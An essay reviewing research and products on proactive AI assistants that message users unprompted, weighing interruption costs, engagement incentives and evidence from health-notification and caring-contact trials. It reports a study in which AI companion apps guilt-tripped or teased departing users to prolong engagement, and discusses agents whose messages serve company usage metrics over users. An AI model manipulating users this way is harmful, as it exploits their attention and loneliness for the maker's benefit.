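Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, apply the same idea to a whole conversation. Their objective is the sum over time of the value of the help given minus λ times the cost of interrupting, with later moments counting for less. λ is the weight the designer gives to intrusion, and when it is high, the best agent rarely speaks. At each turn, PASK's model can stay silent, give quick help such as explaining a term, or search its long-term memory before it decides.

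The test used transcripts of 100 real conversations from work, lessons and daily life, with 3,936 turns in total. Because the conversations were already over, the people in them could not react to the agent. A language model judged the agent's responses against human-edited notes on what help each turn called for. The score was the average of two accuracies, one for turns that called for help and one for turns that did not. PASK's model scored 84.2 out of 100, and the best of the other models, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 80.8. Many other models stayed quiet when no help was needed but often missed turns that called for it. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was right on 93% of the turns that needed no help but only 39% of those that did.

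PASK's model offered help on about 15% of the turns that needed none, or roughly three unneeded remarks per conversation. That rate might be tolerable in a lesson but very annoying at dinner. The score doesn't capture this difference, because it weights missed help and needless help equally, whatever value of λ a user would choose. Training rewarded necessary, well-timed help but didn't measure how much interruptions burdened users. In a small study with twenty real users for each kind of setting, ratings were highest for learning and lowest for daily life.

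### Putting a price on each question

An agent also interrupts when it stops halfway through a task to ask something. Unlike a message about a bill, the question concerns work the user has already requested, but it competes for the same attention. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent ask only if the answer should improve its decision by more than the cost of asking. Suppose an agent is 60% sure which of two flights Dana wants. If the right choice is worth ten points and the wrong one nothing, asking raises the expected result from six to ten, so the question is worth four points. If the agent is equally unsure about her seat, and the right seat is worth one point, the question is worth only 0.4. An agent that considered only its confidence would treat the two questions alike.

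This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping. However, the experimenters set the cost of a question in each condition, so the test shows that agents can respond sensibly to a given cost, but not what that cost should be.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to make that cost more realistic and set an "interruption budget" that limited how many questions an agent could ask. Each question uses one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is not worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. A fairly clear and useful question might use 1.4 units. The units are meant for comparing agents and don't correspond to measured minutes.

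The main test covered eight models and 382 customer-service and shopping tasks. GPT-5.5 simulated the users, starting with a vague request and giving details only when asked. Without a budget, the agents asked about 2.8 questions per task and earned 49.4 of 100 possible points. The table shows the results for budgets of one to three questions.

| Budget per task | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share kept of the gain from asking |
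|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total points, but this figure understates what users give up, because the agents earned much of that total without asking anything. The last column is a better measure. Beyond the third question, one more unit of attention earned only about 1.8 points. The budget is therefore better only for users who would give up more than about two points to save a unit. Reporting this break-even point lets users decide according to how much they value their time.

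The only people in the study were two professional annotators, who read and compared 120 pairs of transcripts. When both conversations contained the same number of questions, they judged the one with the higher calculated cost more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. This supports assigning a higher cost to pointless questions, though reading about someone else's interruptions is different from being interrupted.

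A plain limit also did better than a more sophisticated calculation. Zhang and colleagues added a version of the value-of-information test to agents with the same budget and ran it on three GPT models. With the test, the agents asked about as many questions but chose less useful ones, and they earned 4.6 fewer points at equal attention cost. This shows that a poor estimate of value can be worse than none, but it doesn't refute Dong and colleagues, because the adapted version measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty and left out how much was at stake. Instructing the agents to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%.

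Commercial products may not weigh interruptions in this way. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, examined public information about five widely used coding agents. They found no clear documentation that any of the five calculates the cost of an interruption or treats silence as a deliberate choice, though the companies may do more than they disclose.

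### The costs are guesses

Critics of this view can point out that nobody knows the actual costs. The half minute in Dana's example is invented, and researchers chose the costs in PRISM and the other systems. Even a good estimate would soon be out of date. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their costs are constant, although failing to help matters more near a deadline and a false alarm matters less when someone is visibly stuck.

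One reply is that many decisions don't need precise numbers. If any one of the three quantities in Dana's example is wrong by a factor of two, the threshold stays between 0.11 and 0.36, so the agent should still send a message she is 90% likely to want and hold back one she is 5% likely to want. But the error may be much larger. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug. If an interruption would set Dana back that long, her agent should never interrupt her to save ten minutes. The reply therefore holds for ordinary errors, provided the agent can at least tell deep concentration from idle time. Studies of timing models would need to measure how well agents can do this.

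Another reply is that every rule for sending messages involves a guess about costs. Horvitz noted that a designer who sets a threshold directly implicitly assumes some set of values. So does a developer who allows three notifications a day. Writing the costs down at least lets other people dispute them. Defenders of the permission view can still answer that no amount of saved time makes up for messaging a user without consent.

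### The developer chooses the weights

Even when the costs are accurate, someone has to decide how much weight to give them. A developer who earns more when people open an app has a reason to set the cost of a false alarm low, and users would notice only that the agent messaged them more often. When Fu and colleagues raised PRISM's cost of a false alarm from a quarter of the cost of a miss to slightly above it, false alarms fell from 30% to 23% of offers, but the share of chances to help that PRISM caught also fell, from 100% to 90%.

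Users could set the weights themselves. LookOut let people do this in 1999, either by entering values for the outcomes or by choosing the thresholds for asking and acting. Few people could say what a false alarm is worth on a scale from zero to one. They may find it easier to say how many useless messages they would accept to get one useful one. An answer of four sets the threshold at 0.2, and an answer of one sets it at 0.5. Most users would probably keep the default, so the developer's choice would still matter.

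Ferreira proposes combining weighing with permission. The user gives the agent a standing mandate that they can revoke, and the agent weighs messages only within it. Dana might allow messages about money and leave the agent to judge which ones are worth sending. The mandate keeps the developer from adding hotel offers, but the developer's weights still determine how often she hears from the agent about money. Ferreira reports no test of the proposal.

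### Small costs add up

The calculation also treats each message separately, which is a problem when interruptions make one another worse. If ten apps each send Dana four messages a day, and each message takes half a minute of her time, she loses twenty minutes a day. That total is worthwhile if every message is worth the interruption. But a fifth alert within an hour may be more disruptive than the first, and people may respond less to each message as the number grows, an effect called habituation. When this happens, each app makes the others' messages more disruptive or less effective, and its own calculation leaves out that harm.

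To remedy this, Horvitz and colleagues suggested an "attention manager" in the operating system that would see messages from every source and decide which to deliver. An agent that already reads a user's notifications could do the same job. It would have to judge the value of each message itself, since app developers would have an incentive to rate their own messages as urgent. Judging the messages would require the agent to read more private information, and it would give one company control over how much weight each message receives.

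A simpler remedy is a message budget, which caps how many unprompted messages an agent may send in a given period. A message then has to be worth more than the interruption it causes, because it also uses up part of the allowance that a later message might need. If Dana's agent may write three times a day, it should not use its last message at noon to tell her about a small saving when her flight leaves that evening. A strict cap would still block the cancellation notice if the agent had misjudged what the day would bring and used all three messages, so the budget needs the same exception for serious losses as the permission rule.

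## The view that a good assistant reaches out on its own

Companies that sell AI assistants tend to hold a third view, that a good assistant contacts its user without being asked. They accept that some messages will be unwelcome, but they expect the assistant to write by default and learn from the user's reactions. A user who wants fewer messages therefore has to say so.

### The case for not waiting

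OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) gives a short version of the argument in announcing a feature that did research overnight and presented the results each morning. It argues that asking a chatbot for help is "limited by what you know to ask for" and leaves every next step to the user. Dana never thought to ask about her discount, so an assistant that waited for a question would not have used her sign-up email.

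Siegler (2026) adds in *Profoundly Proactive* that people often can't think of anything to ask an assistant that can do almost everything. They try one task a friend recommended and then get stuck. Siegler calls this the "blank page" problem and thinks messages from the assistant solve it by showing people what it can do and then encouraging them to keep using it. The messages also help with chores that people could do themselves but find so tedious that they put them off until it is too late.

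*The Economist*, which Siegler quotes, describes Siegler as an investor as well as a blogger, and technology investors can gain when new products keep their users. This is relevant to the step in the argument about keeping people going, because doing so always helps the company but helps users only if the later tasks are worth doing.

Helping users past the blank page is a fairly weak reason to interrupt them, because an assistant can show its suggestions when they open the app, without breaking their concentration. Meta's assistant Muse has a feed that works this way, though Siegler finds direct nudges far more powerful. An assistant has a better reason to message first when the user has missed something that can't wait for a digest.

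OpenAI's early testing suggests that people can say more about what they want than the argument assumes. Many of the college students who tried Pulse began to find it useful once they started telling ChatGPT what they wanted to see. But one student, who had been planning time off during a stay in Taiwan, praised an update about train tickets that they would never have looked for. People may need to name a subject before an assistant can find them something useful and unexpected within it, which is roughly what consent by category allows.

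### The products in December 2026

OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026. A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT that has its own cloud computer, keeps working between conversations and can use the apps its owner connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2, announces their expansion to the Plus plan worldwide and promises they will "find ways to help before you ask". Its first example is Dana's problem, an unexpected increase in an internet bill. In another, the dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request.

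Dots can also text users outside the app if the user turns texting on. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, they began texting some American subscribers in late October "with updates that may be relevant for you". "May be relevant" is a much lower standard than being worth the interruption. Since November, dots connected to health data have also been able to suggest another time for a workout when a meeting conflicts with it, or remind users about preventive care.

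OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what the dot does on its own and can pause it at any time. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the controls in more detail. When a dot does background research on its own initiative, it uses tools that can read but not change anything. Users can write Custom Rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and they can watch and redirect the work in an activity view. These controls mainly govern what a dot does, not how often it writes. A rule that requires approval may even add messages, because the dot has to ask for permission.

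Defaults also matter. In September OpenAI changed the default for new connections to health data, so that ChatGPT can use the data when relevant without asking each time. It said that more than 70% of users had already chosen this setting. Users who would rather be asked can still change it, but only if they know it exists.

Meta released Muse in September 2026, and six weeks later it was still at the top of Apple's App Store, according to Siegler. Muse works through a text conversation, and users can tell it what to look for and how often. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) had it collect news every couple of hours and search eBay for vintage electronics twice a day. A person must approve any purchase. According to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that Muse keeps passwords and card numbers in a store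 it cannot read, which protects users against theft but does not stop Muse from sending too many messages.

Google's Gemini Tasks is closer to the permission view. Sood (2026) reports in *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration* that Gemini can text users first about price drops, deliveries, travel plans and subscription renewals, and can send a daily briefing. Users must enable Tasks in the Gemini app and then set up the text channel, which is available only in the United States and in a test version of Google Messages. Many of these messages are about something the user asked Gemini to watch, such as the price of a flight. Anthropic is entering the same market with Duet, an assistant that Siegler described in late October as part of a fast response to its rivals.

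OpenAI has retired Pulse. Its notice, *ChatGPT Pulse*, concludes that unprompted help works best when it is "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". People who liked the morning updates can now give ChatGPT a standing instruction to schedule a daily briefing, while OpenAI's dots look for occasions to message users unprompted.

### What early users report

Several reviewers valued what their dots noticed. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes rescheduling a flight when the dot warned that the new time would conflict with an unread meeting request. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* credits a dot with spotting something the reviewer had completely missed. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), who had been among the "biggest skeptics" of proactive agents, describes setting up a dot and, without giving it any instructions, receiving observations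 that "honestly amazed" the reporter, which is the experience the makers promise.

Radochia's case is less clear. Muse found an important email that the reviewer had missed, but only after Radochia connected the inbox and told Muse to search it for product offers. The first list of eBay bargains was poor, and it improved when Radochia asked for items in excellent condition that were available to buy immediately. These are good results from delegated work, but they don't show that Muse would have chosen well on its own.

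Shipper also had frequent trouble with permissions and dropped messages, and advised most readers to wait a week or two before trying a dot. Dropped messages are especially serious when people rely on an agent to warn them. If Dana stops checking her bills because her agent does it, and a warning fails to arrive, she will assume nothing is wrong, which leaves her less safe than if she had no agent and still checked the bills herself.

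A dot starts with little access and asks for more as its tasks require it. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees (2026) found these requests natural and well paced, not annoying. They came while Voorhees was giving the dot work, so the reason for each one was probably obvious. A request for access to someone's bank account when no task is under way might be much less welcome.

Other people object to the access itself. ABC News quotes Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant who would not trust Meta with so much personal information. It also quotes Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who advises against installing Muse because attackers could use its access to take over a user's "digital life". An agent that watches for problems needs that access constantly. It can also notice more with each account it is connected to, so its maker always has a reason to ask for access to more of them.

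These reviews are weak evidence about the balance of good and bad messages. The reviewers write about technology for a living, and most had used the products for days or weeks. They describe the messages that impressed them but don't report how many useless ones they received. That number matters because one saved meeting could easily justify four false alarms, but probably not forty.

### A message that also serves its sender

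The message about Dana's bill helps both Dana and the company that makes her agent, because she opens the app and is reminded why she pays for it. Their interests diverge when a message brings her back to the app without helping her. Both kinds of message add the same visit to the company's usage figures.

The strength of this conflict depends on how the company earns money. A company that charges a flat subscription has to pay for every background run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that dots were at first limited to the Pro plan partly because they need so much computing. This gives OpenAI some reason to restrain them, though subscribers who never hear from their dots may cancel. Meta gives Muse users a free weekly allowance and charges $20 a month for a larger one. Radochia's news and eBay searches used about 6% of the weekly allowance each day. An agent that keeps proposing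 useful background jobs will bring its user closer to paying.

Shopping could make the conflict worse. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, which Keverenge describes, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner and suggests two meals to order, with prices. Many people would welcome this, but if a company took a commission on such orders, it would profit from an agent that suggested meals too often. The user would still have to approve each order, which would prevent unwanted purchases, but the suggestions could still interrupt their evening.

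OpenAI limited Pulse to one set of updates a day, which ended with a message that there was nothing more. The company said the aim was "not to keep you scrolling". But each update disappeared at the end of the day unless the user saved it or asked about it, which gave people a reason to look every morning. Pulse could also ask the user a question, such as what kind of hotel they preferred. The answer would improve the next day's suggestions and tell OpenAI more about the user.

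Even the wording of a notification can serve either the user or the company. "Your gate is now B12" tells a traveller what she needs to know, while "There is news about your flight" makes her open the app to find out. The vaguer wording is sometimes better for privacy, so it isn't proof of bad intent. If users could choose how much detail appears, the company could no longer use privacy as an excuse for being vague with those who want the detail.

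### Companions that write first

The conflict is greatest in companion apps, where the conversation is the product. In July 2025 Business Insider reported, citing leaked guidelines for contractors, that Meta was training customizable chatbots to send users follow-up messages. Meta confirmed that it was testing these messages. A chatbot could send one only within 14 days after the user started a conversation, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user didn't answer the first follow-up, the chatbot would send no more.

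The last limit is good because it counts silence as a refusal, whereas Miru treats it as a reason to write. But a user who has sent five messages has shown interest without agreeing to be contacted. They may have sent all five in two minutes out of curiosity and not want to hear from the chatbot again. The limits also seem to apply to each chatbot separately, so a person who tried six characters in a week could receive six follow-ups.

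Other companion apps pressure people who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined 1,200 real farewells in six popular apps. In about two in five, the companion responded with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for going or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six apps, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companions can be built without them.

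The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies to a goodbye produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as neutral ones. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, not enjoyment. People also felt more manipulated and became more inclined to stop using the app. These were replies to users who were already talking, not unprompted messages, but the results show that a developer who judges messages by how many people answer could select for ones that users resent.

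OpenAI and Anthropic have both published statements against this kind of design. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not because they feel compelled. In the late-2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own and to support users' ties with other people. Both documents would rule out a greeting meant to make a lonely person feel guilty.

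They help less with how often an agent writes to the user, which usually depends on code. A model trained never to seek attention may still write something friendly and harmless every time the code wakes it.

A company's measures of success may matter more than its rules for the model. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. This is a sensible test for conversations the user starts, but someone who receives an unprompted message didn't come for anything. OpenAI added that it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Unprompted messages can directly raise the return rate, so it stops being a reliable sign of usefulness once an agent writes first.

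### When a check-in is welcome

Defenders of check-ins can reply that some people want them. A widower who speaks to nobody for days may like being asked how he slept, even if the question has no practical purpose. The woman who regretted not attending a certain school was moved when her agent looked it up, because the agent had acted without being asked.

Some evidence supports this reply. ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people, starts conversations and suggests activities. New York State's Office for the Aging, which has given it to hundreds of residents, announced in 2023 that the robot had reduced loneliness among users by 95%. That figure is based on users' own reports, without a comparison group, and people who disliked the robot may have declined or returned it. Still, it suggests that many older people who accept such a device are happy for it to speak first.

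Other evidence gives reason not to assume that more contact is better for a lonely person. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants decided how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. They also started the conversations themselves, so the study did not test the effect of check-ins from the assistant.

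A lonely user is also less likely to turn a companion away, so a company would struggle to tell comfort from dependence from replies alone. The agent could ask once whether the user would like a message on some days, and stop if two or three go unanswered. The widower could then have his morning question without the agent sending one to everyone who has mentioned a bad week to a chatbot. Someone who thinks assistants should reach out freely may object that the loneliest people won't accept an offer that makes them admit they're lonely. The agent could avoid this by offering a daily chat about the news or the garden.

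### The facts in dispute

Better evidence would not settle the whole disagreement. People who think Dana's attention belongs to her will want the agent to ask first even if its messages help. But the makers' case and the weighing of benefits against drawbacks both depend on messages changing what people do. If a warning about a bill makes Dana open an app and then carry on as before, the message has interrupted her without helping.

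This view also depends on unprompted messages continuing to have an effect. An agent that writes whenever it finds something useful will send hundreds of messages a year. If people respond much less to the tenth message than to the first, a strict limit on messages could do more good than unlimited contact, even for users who never complain.

Complaints are disputed evidence of whether users welcome unprompted messages. Companies that let an agent write by default rely on users to object or switch it off, which works if annoyed users do so early. If most of them just stop reading, the company will see few complaints, but its agent will no longer be able to warn them about a cancelled flight. Ignoring a message doesn't always signal annoyance, though, because its first line may have told the person everything they needed.

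The views also differ on how much to trust a model's sense of timing. If an agent can tell when Dana is free, it can give her far more help with little disruption, which weakens the practical case for silence. Otherwise, she may be better off choosing the hours herself.

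## Do messages change what people do, or only whether they open the app?

When Dana's agent messages her about her internet bill, she may open the app, ask her provider for the lower price, and pay less. A developer can automatically count how often she opens the app, but she benefits only if she pays less. Some researchers who test health messages have likewise counted app visits, while others have measured what people did next. One large trial measured both and got different results.

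### JOOL: a small increase in logging

JOOL is a commercial well-being app used mainly by office workers. Users rate their sleep, energy, eating and other parts of their day from 0 to 100, and the app sends advice based on their ratings. For example, it might suggest meditation to someone who reports low energy. *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) analysed 89 days of data from 1,255 users. Each day the software picked one of six times and, with equal probability, either sent a message or sent nothing.

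After a message, users were 3.9% more likely, in relative terms, to log their ratings within 24 hours, and the data were compatible with anything from about 1% to 8%. If 30 in 100 users log on a day without a message, about 31 would log after one, so it would take roughly 85 messages to get one extra entry. The effect looked larger at weekends (8.7%) than on weekdays (2.5%), but that difference could be due to chance.

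Users must enter their ratings before they can do anything else in the app, so an entry shows little more than that someone opened the app. The study did not measure whether anyone meditated. The researchers received anonymous data without the ratings themselves, so they couldn't check whether the messages made people feel more energetic. Some of the researchers worked for JOOL Health, which makes the app.

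Bidargaddi and colleagues had reason to count entries, because most people abandon health apps quickly and an app can't help someone who has stopped opening it. They also cite evidence that people who track their behaviour tend to improve it, in which case each entry is a small part of the treatment. This is a fair defence of an app built around self-tracking, but it is much less convincing for an agent that asks Dana how her week is going, unless answering does her some good.

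### myBPmyLife: more app use but no measurable change in behaviour

The myBPmyLife trial measured both app use and behaviour. It enrolled 602 people with high blood pressure in Michigan and followed them for six months. All of them received a blood pressure monitor and a smartwatch. Half also received push notifications and an app in which they could set goals, see their progress and look up foods with less sodium.

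In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, the software had a 25% chance of sending a notification at each of four times a day that participants had chosen. Half the notifications encouraged walking and half encouraged low-sodium food. The wording was tailored to things like the weather, the person's mobility and the day they usually bought groceries. The analysis covered 287 people and 187,517 of these decision points, with about one notification per person per day. The table shows the results. The 95% confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

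| Type of notification | What the researchers measured | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Steps in the next hour | +1% | −2% to +4% |
| Food | Low-sodium choices recorded in the next 24 hours | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Food | Use of the app in the next hour | +96% | +81% to +110% |
| Food | Clicks and searches in the app in the next hour | +94% | +72% to +116% |
| Food | Searches for low-sodium food in the next hour | +113% | +73% to +153% |

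The researchers suggest that the trial may have been too small to detect the notifications' effect on behaviour. This hardly matters for walking, because participants took an average of 456 steps in the hour after a decision point, so even a 4% increase would be only about 18 steps. The result for food is less certain, since the data are consistent with either a small improvement or a larger decline. Participants also had to record their food choices in the app, so the trial would have missed someone who bought unsalted nuts but didn't record it.

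The increase in app use is an exploratory result, because the researchers chose those measures after designing the trial. Such results are more often due to chance, since researchers can try many measures and report the ones that look interesting. Here the effect is so large, and so similar across three measures, that chance is an unlikely explanation. But it may matter less than its size suggests, because if a participant used the app in 5% of hours without a notification, doubling that would produce one extra visit for every twenty notifications. Some of those visits may also have just happened earlier than they otherwise would have. If a message led someone to look up soups at five instead of six, a one-hour window would count that as a gain. JOOL's 24-hour window is less open to this problem, which may partly explain why its effect was so much smaller.

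The food notifications encouraged people to use the app to find alternatives, and many recipients took the first step. But the trial found no sign that they went on to record better choices.

### What the whole package achieved

The app and notifications together did appear to help. After six months, the group that had them walked 489 more steps a day than the comparison group and consumed 285 milligrams less sodium, about 9% of what participants had consumed at the start. The researchers offer two explanations for why this could happen even though the notifications had no measurable short-term effect on either behaviour.

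One explanation is that the app's goals and feedback changed people's behavior, and the notifications helped by bringing people back to it. If so, opening the app was somewhat useful even when the advice in the message wasn't. The researchers point to studies in which people who used health apps more had better results, but people who are determined to get healthier probably also use their apps more. The trial can't test this explanation because everyone who received the app also received notifications. A third group with the app and no notifications would have shown how much the messages added.

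The other explanation is that the notifications changed behaviour in ways the short-term measures missed. Someone might read a message at lunch and walk after dinner, or gradually learn which foods contain a lot of sodium. This is possible, but almost all of the effect on steps would have to come after the first hour. Participants received a walking notification about every second day, and the data are consistent with at most 18 extra steps in the hour after each one. That would explain only nine steps of the 489-step daily difference. The researchers recommend that future trials also measure steps over 24 hours and food choices over 48 hours. These measures would test for delayed effects, which could otherwise be used to defend almost any message that seems to do nothing.

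Changes in app use over time are just as hard to interpret. The food notifications brought people to the app, but this effect shrank over the six months, though it didn't disappear. Participants may have grown tired of the messages, or they may have learned which foods to buy and no longer needed to look them up. A developer couldn't tell from the drop in visits alone whether the notifications had stopped helping people or had already taught them what they needed.

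Blood pressure, the distal outcome, did not fall more with the app and notifications than in the comparison group. Most participants had only mildly raised blood pressure, and the comparison group was also measuring it at home, so there may have been little room for improvement. The same paper describes BP Home, a trial in which more than 2,000 patients used either an ordinary monitor or one connected to a phone app. Blood pressure fell by more than 10 points in both groups, with no significant difference between them. So an app can be popular, and even improve habits, without improving the condition it is meant to treat.

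Trials that follow patients' health directly are hard to complete. *The ManageHF Just-in-Time Adaptive Mobile App Interventions to Promote Self-Management* (Dorsch, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes one for people recently hospitalized with heart failure. Everyone used the app to monitor themselves, and the trial randomly assigned who also received two kinds of help, one for worsening symptoms and one for diet. People whose answers to a daily survey suggested poor health received up to three notifications a day, and the app messaged those in the diet group when they entered a grocery store or restaurant. The main outcome combined deaths, returns to hospital and quality of life. This design came closer to isolating the effect of the messages, although the help also included new content in the app. But the trial needed about 500 people and stopped after enrolling 62, so it can't show whether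 the messages worked.

An earlier pilot of LowSalt4Life, an app that also sends notifications in shops and restaurants, had better results. According to *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps*, people with the app reduced their sodium intake more over eight weeks than people without it. But the comparison group had no app, so, as with myBPmyLife, it is unclear whether the notifications or the rest of the app caused the difference.

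### HeartSteps: a walk in the next half hour

The HeartSteps trial provides better evidence that a message can change behaviour directly. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports the six-week trial of 44 adults. At each decision point, the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to break up a period of sitting, or nothing.

A suggestion to walk raised the number of steps in the next half hour by 24% on average, or about 60 steps. The 35 steps mentioned earlier is the average for both kinds of suggestion. According to Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, the suggested walks were meant to last about ten minutes, which is roughly 1,000 steps. The average gain would be 60 steps if one suggestion in seventeen led to a full walk that the person would not otherwise have taken,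 and the other sixteen had no effect. Many people probably took shorter walks instead, but the calculation shows that messages can increase walking on average even if most of them fail. That failure rate may be acceptable if people can dismiss the unsuccessful messages at a glance.

The effect also faded. At the start of the trial, a suggestion to walk increased steps by 107%, or about 270 steps, equivalent to a full extra walk for every four suggestions. If the effect declined steadily from there and averaged 24%, it would have reached zero after about four weeks. The average therefore combines a strong early effect with little or no later effect, and it would be a poor guide to what an agent could achieve over a year.

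The suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect on steps. They may have been useless, but steps are also a poor measure of whether people followed them, because someone can stand up and stretch for a minute while hardly taking a step.

HeartSteps and myBPmyLife both sent activity suggestions tailored to circumstances such as the weather, at times the recipients had chosen, but only HeartSteps found a clear effect. The different time windows don't explain this, because sixty extra steps would have been a 13% increase in the hour that myBPmyLife measured, far above the 4% maximum consistent with its data. Fading doesn't seem to be the reason either, since myBPmyLife tested for a change in the effect over time and found none.

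A more likely explanation is that HeartSteps recruited sedentary adults, while the myBPmyLife participants were already walking about 7,400 steps a day. Walking notifications increased steps by 4% among the less active myBPmyLife participants. This is another exploratory result, and the effect is small, but it fits the idea that a suggestion to walk helps people who have been sitting still. HeartSteps was also much smaller, and small trials with positive results often overestimate the effect.

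HeartSteps notifications included the suggestion itself, so people could follow it without opening the app. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later statistical study, used data from 37 HeartSteps participants but excluded those who had never interacted with the app, which left 27. A developer who evaluated messages this way would miss anyone who read suggestions on the lock screen and went for a walk without ever interacting with the app.

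Even extra walking may be the wrong goal. In the second version of HeartSteps, the software learned to choose suggestions that would increase steps in the next thirty minutes. The team is now preparing a third version that aims to improve how people feel about physical activity, and it has redesigned the walking suggestions to include something pleasant. Gazi and colleagues cite recent research linking lasting activity more closely to these feelings than to short bouts of exercise. However, a cheerful message might improve what people report about walking without making them walk more.

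Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that software that learns which health messages to send is often rewarded for short-term behaviour. An agent rewarded for app opens would be learning from something even less related to what its user cares about.

### Caring contacts: messages that ask for nothing

The trials discussed so far tested messages that suggest an action. Caring contacts are brief messages that express concern for people who have been at risk of suicide, usually without asking for anything. They are the closest equivalent in medical research to an agent's check-in, though they go to people who have been through a crisis and come from an organisation involved in their care.

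University of Washington's *It doesn’t take much for soldiers to feel cared for* describes a trial led by Kate Comtois among 658 soldiers and Marines at risk of suicide. Everyone received standard care, and half also received eleven texts over a year, including one on their birthday. The texts had no significant effect on either of the trial's primary outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and incidents that led to a hospital stay or medical evacuation.

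Two secondary outcomes were more encouraging. About 80% of those who received texts had suicidal thoughts at some point during the year, compared with 88% of the others, and 9% attempted suicide, compared with 15%. Comtois called the reduction in attempts the most significant finding. It would be the most important if real, but it was one of several secondary outcomes, so it could be due to chance. In addition, about 30% of participants missed the final assessment. The finding is a strong reason for another trial, but it doesn't show that the texts prevented attempts.

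Three hospitals in western Sydney later tested nine texts, sent over a year, with 804 people they had treated for self-harm. The texts expressed concern and encouraged people to call crisis services if they needed help. Over two years, people who received the texts returned to hospital for self-harm 22% less often than those who did not. The time until a first return, the other primary outcome, did not change, and about a quarter of each group returned at least once. The texts therefore seem to have reduced repeated episodes among people who returned several times, whereas in the military trial fewer people made any attempt.

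In the Sydney study, only people offered the texts had to consent, and the researchers left out anyone who refused. People who accept such texts may differ from those who don't, so the texted group and the comparison group may have had different risks from the start.

*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 trials that measured further attempts. The odds of another attempt were 28% lower with brief help than without it. If 15% of people would make another attempt without brief help, about 11% would with it. But brief help included phone calls and short courses of therapy as well as letters and postcards, so this result doesn't show what a message achieves alone.

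*Caring contacts for suicide prevention* is narrower, covering six trials of caring contacts with 6,218 people. Its main outcome is death by suicide, which matters most but is so rare that even thousands of participants may not be enough to detect a difference. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* (2026) describes the evidence on deaths and on hospital visits for self-harm as mixed, though some data suggest fewer self-reported attempts over a year.

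The Hospitalist reports on an analysis of 186,514 callers to a US crisis line for veterans, in which sending callers caring letters was associated with more outpatient mental health care but not with fewer deaths. This resembles myBPmyLife, where notifications brought people to the app without a measurable change in what they ate. But a clinic visit matters far more than opening an app, and the care may have helped in ways that a count of deaths wouldn't show.

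This evidence gives only limited support to check-ins from an agent. The Sydney patients knew their texts were automated, so a message may help even when nobody typed it. But the texts came from a hospital that had treated them, and the texts directed them to people who could help. They received nine texts in a year, whereas an agent that greets its user every morning sends 365. The evidence also comes from people at high risk, who had more to gain than someone having an ordinary week.

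An agent can hold a conversation, which the Sydney texts could not. AFSP's *Effectiveness of two way caring texts vs one way caring texts* describes a trial, designed for 894 people, that compares two-way texts, one-way texts and usual care. The researchers expected the two-way texts to work better. If they do, that would favour sending messages when a person or an agent is ready to answer replies, although a reply from a trained crisis worker may help more than one from an assistant.

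### When a language model writes the message

Stock messages may fail because they are dull or don't suit the reader, and a language model could improve on both. In *The Last JITAI?* (Haag, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, an older model, health professionals and laypeople all wrote messages encouraging exercise for the same fictional heart patients. People who rated all the messages preferred GPT-4's and expected them to be more effective. Since the patients were fictional, the study couldn't test whether the messages would get anyone to exercise more.

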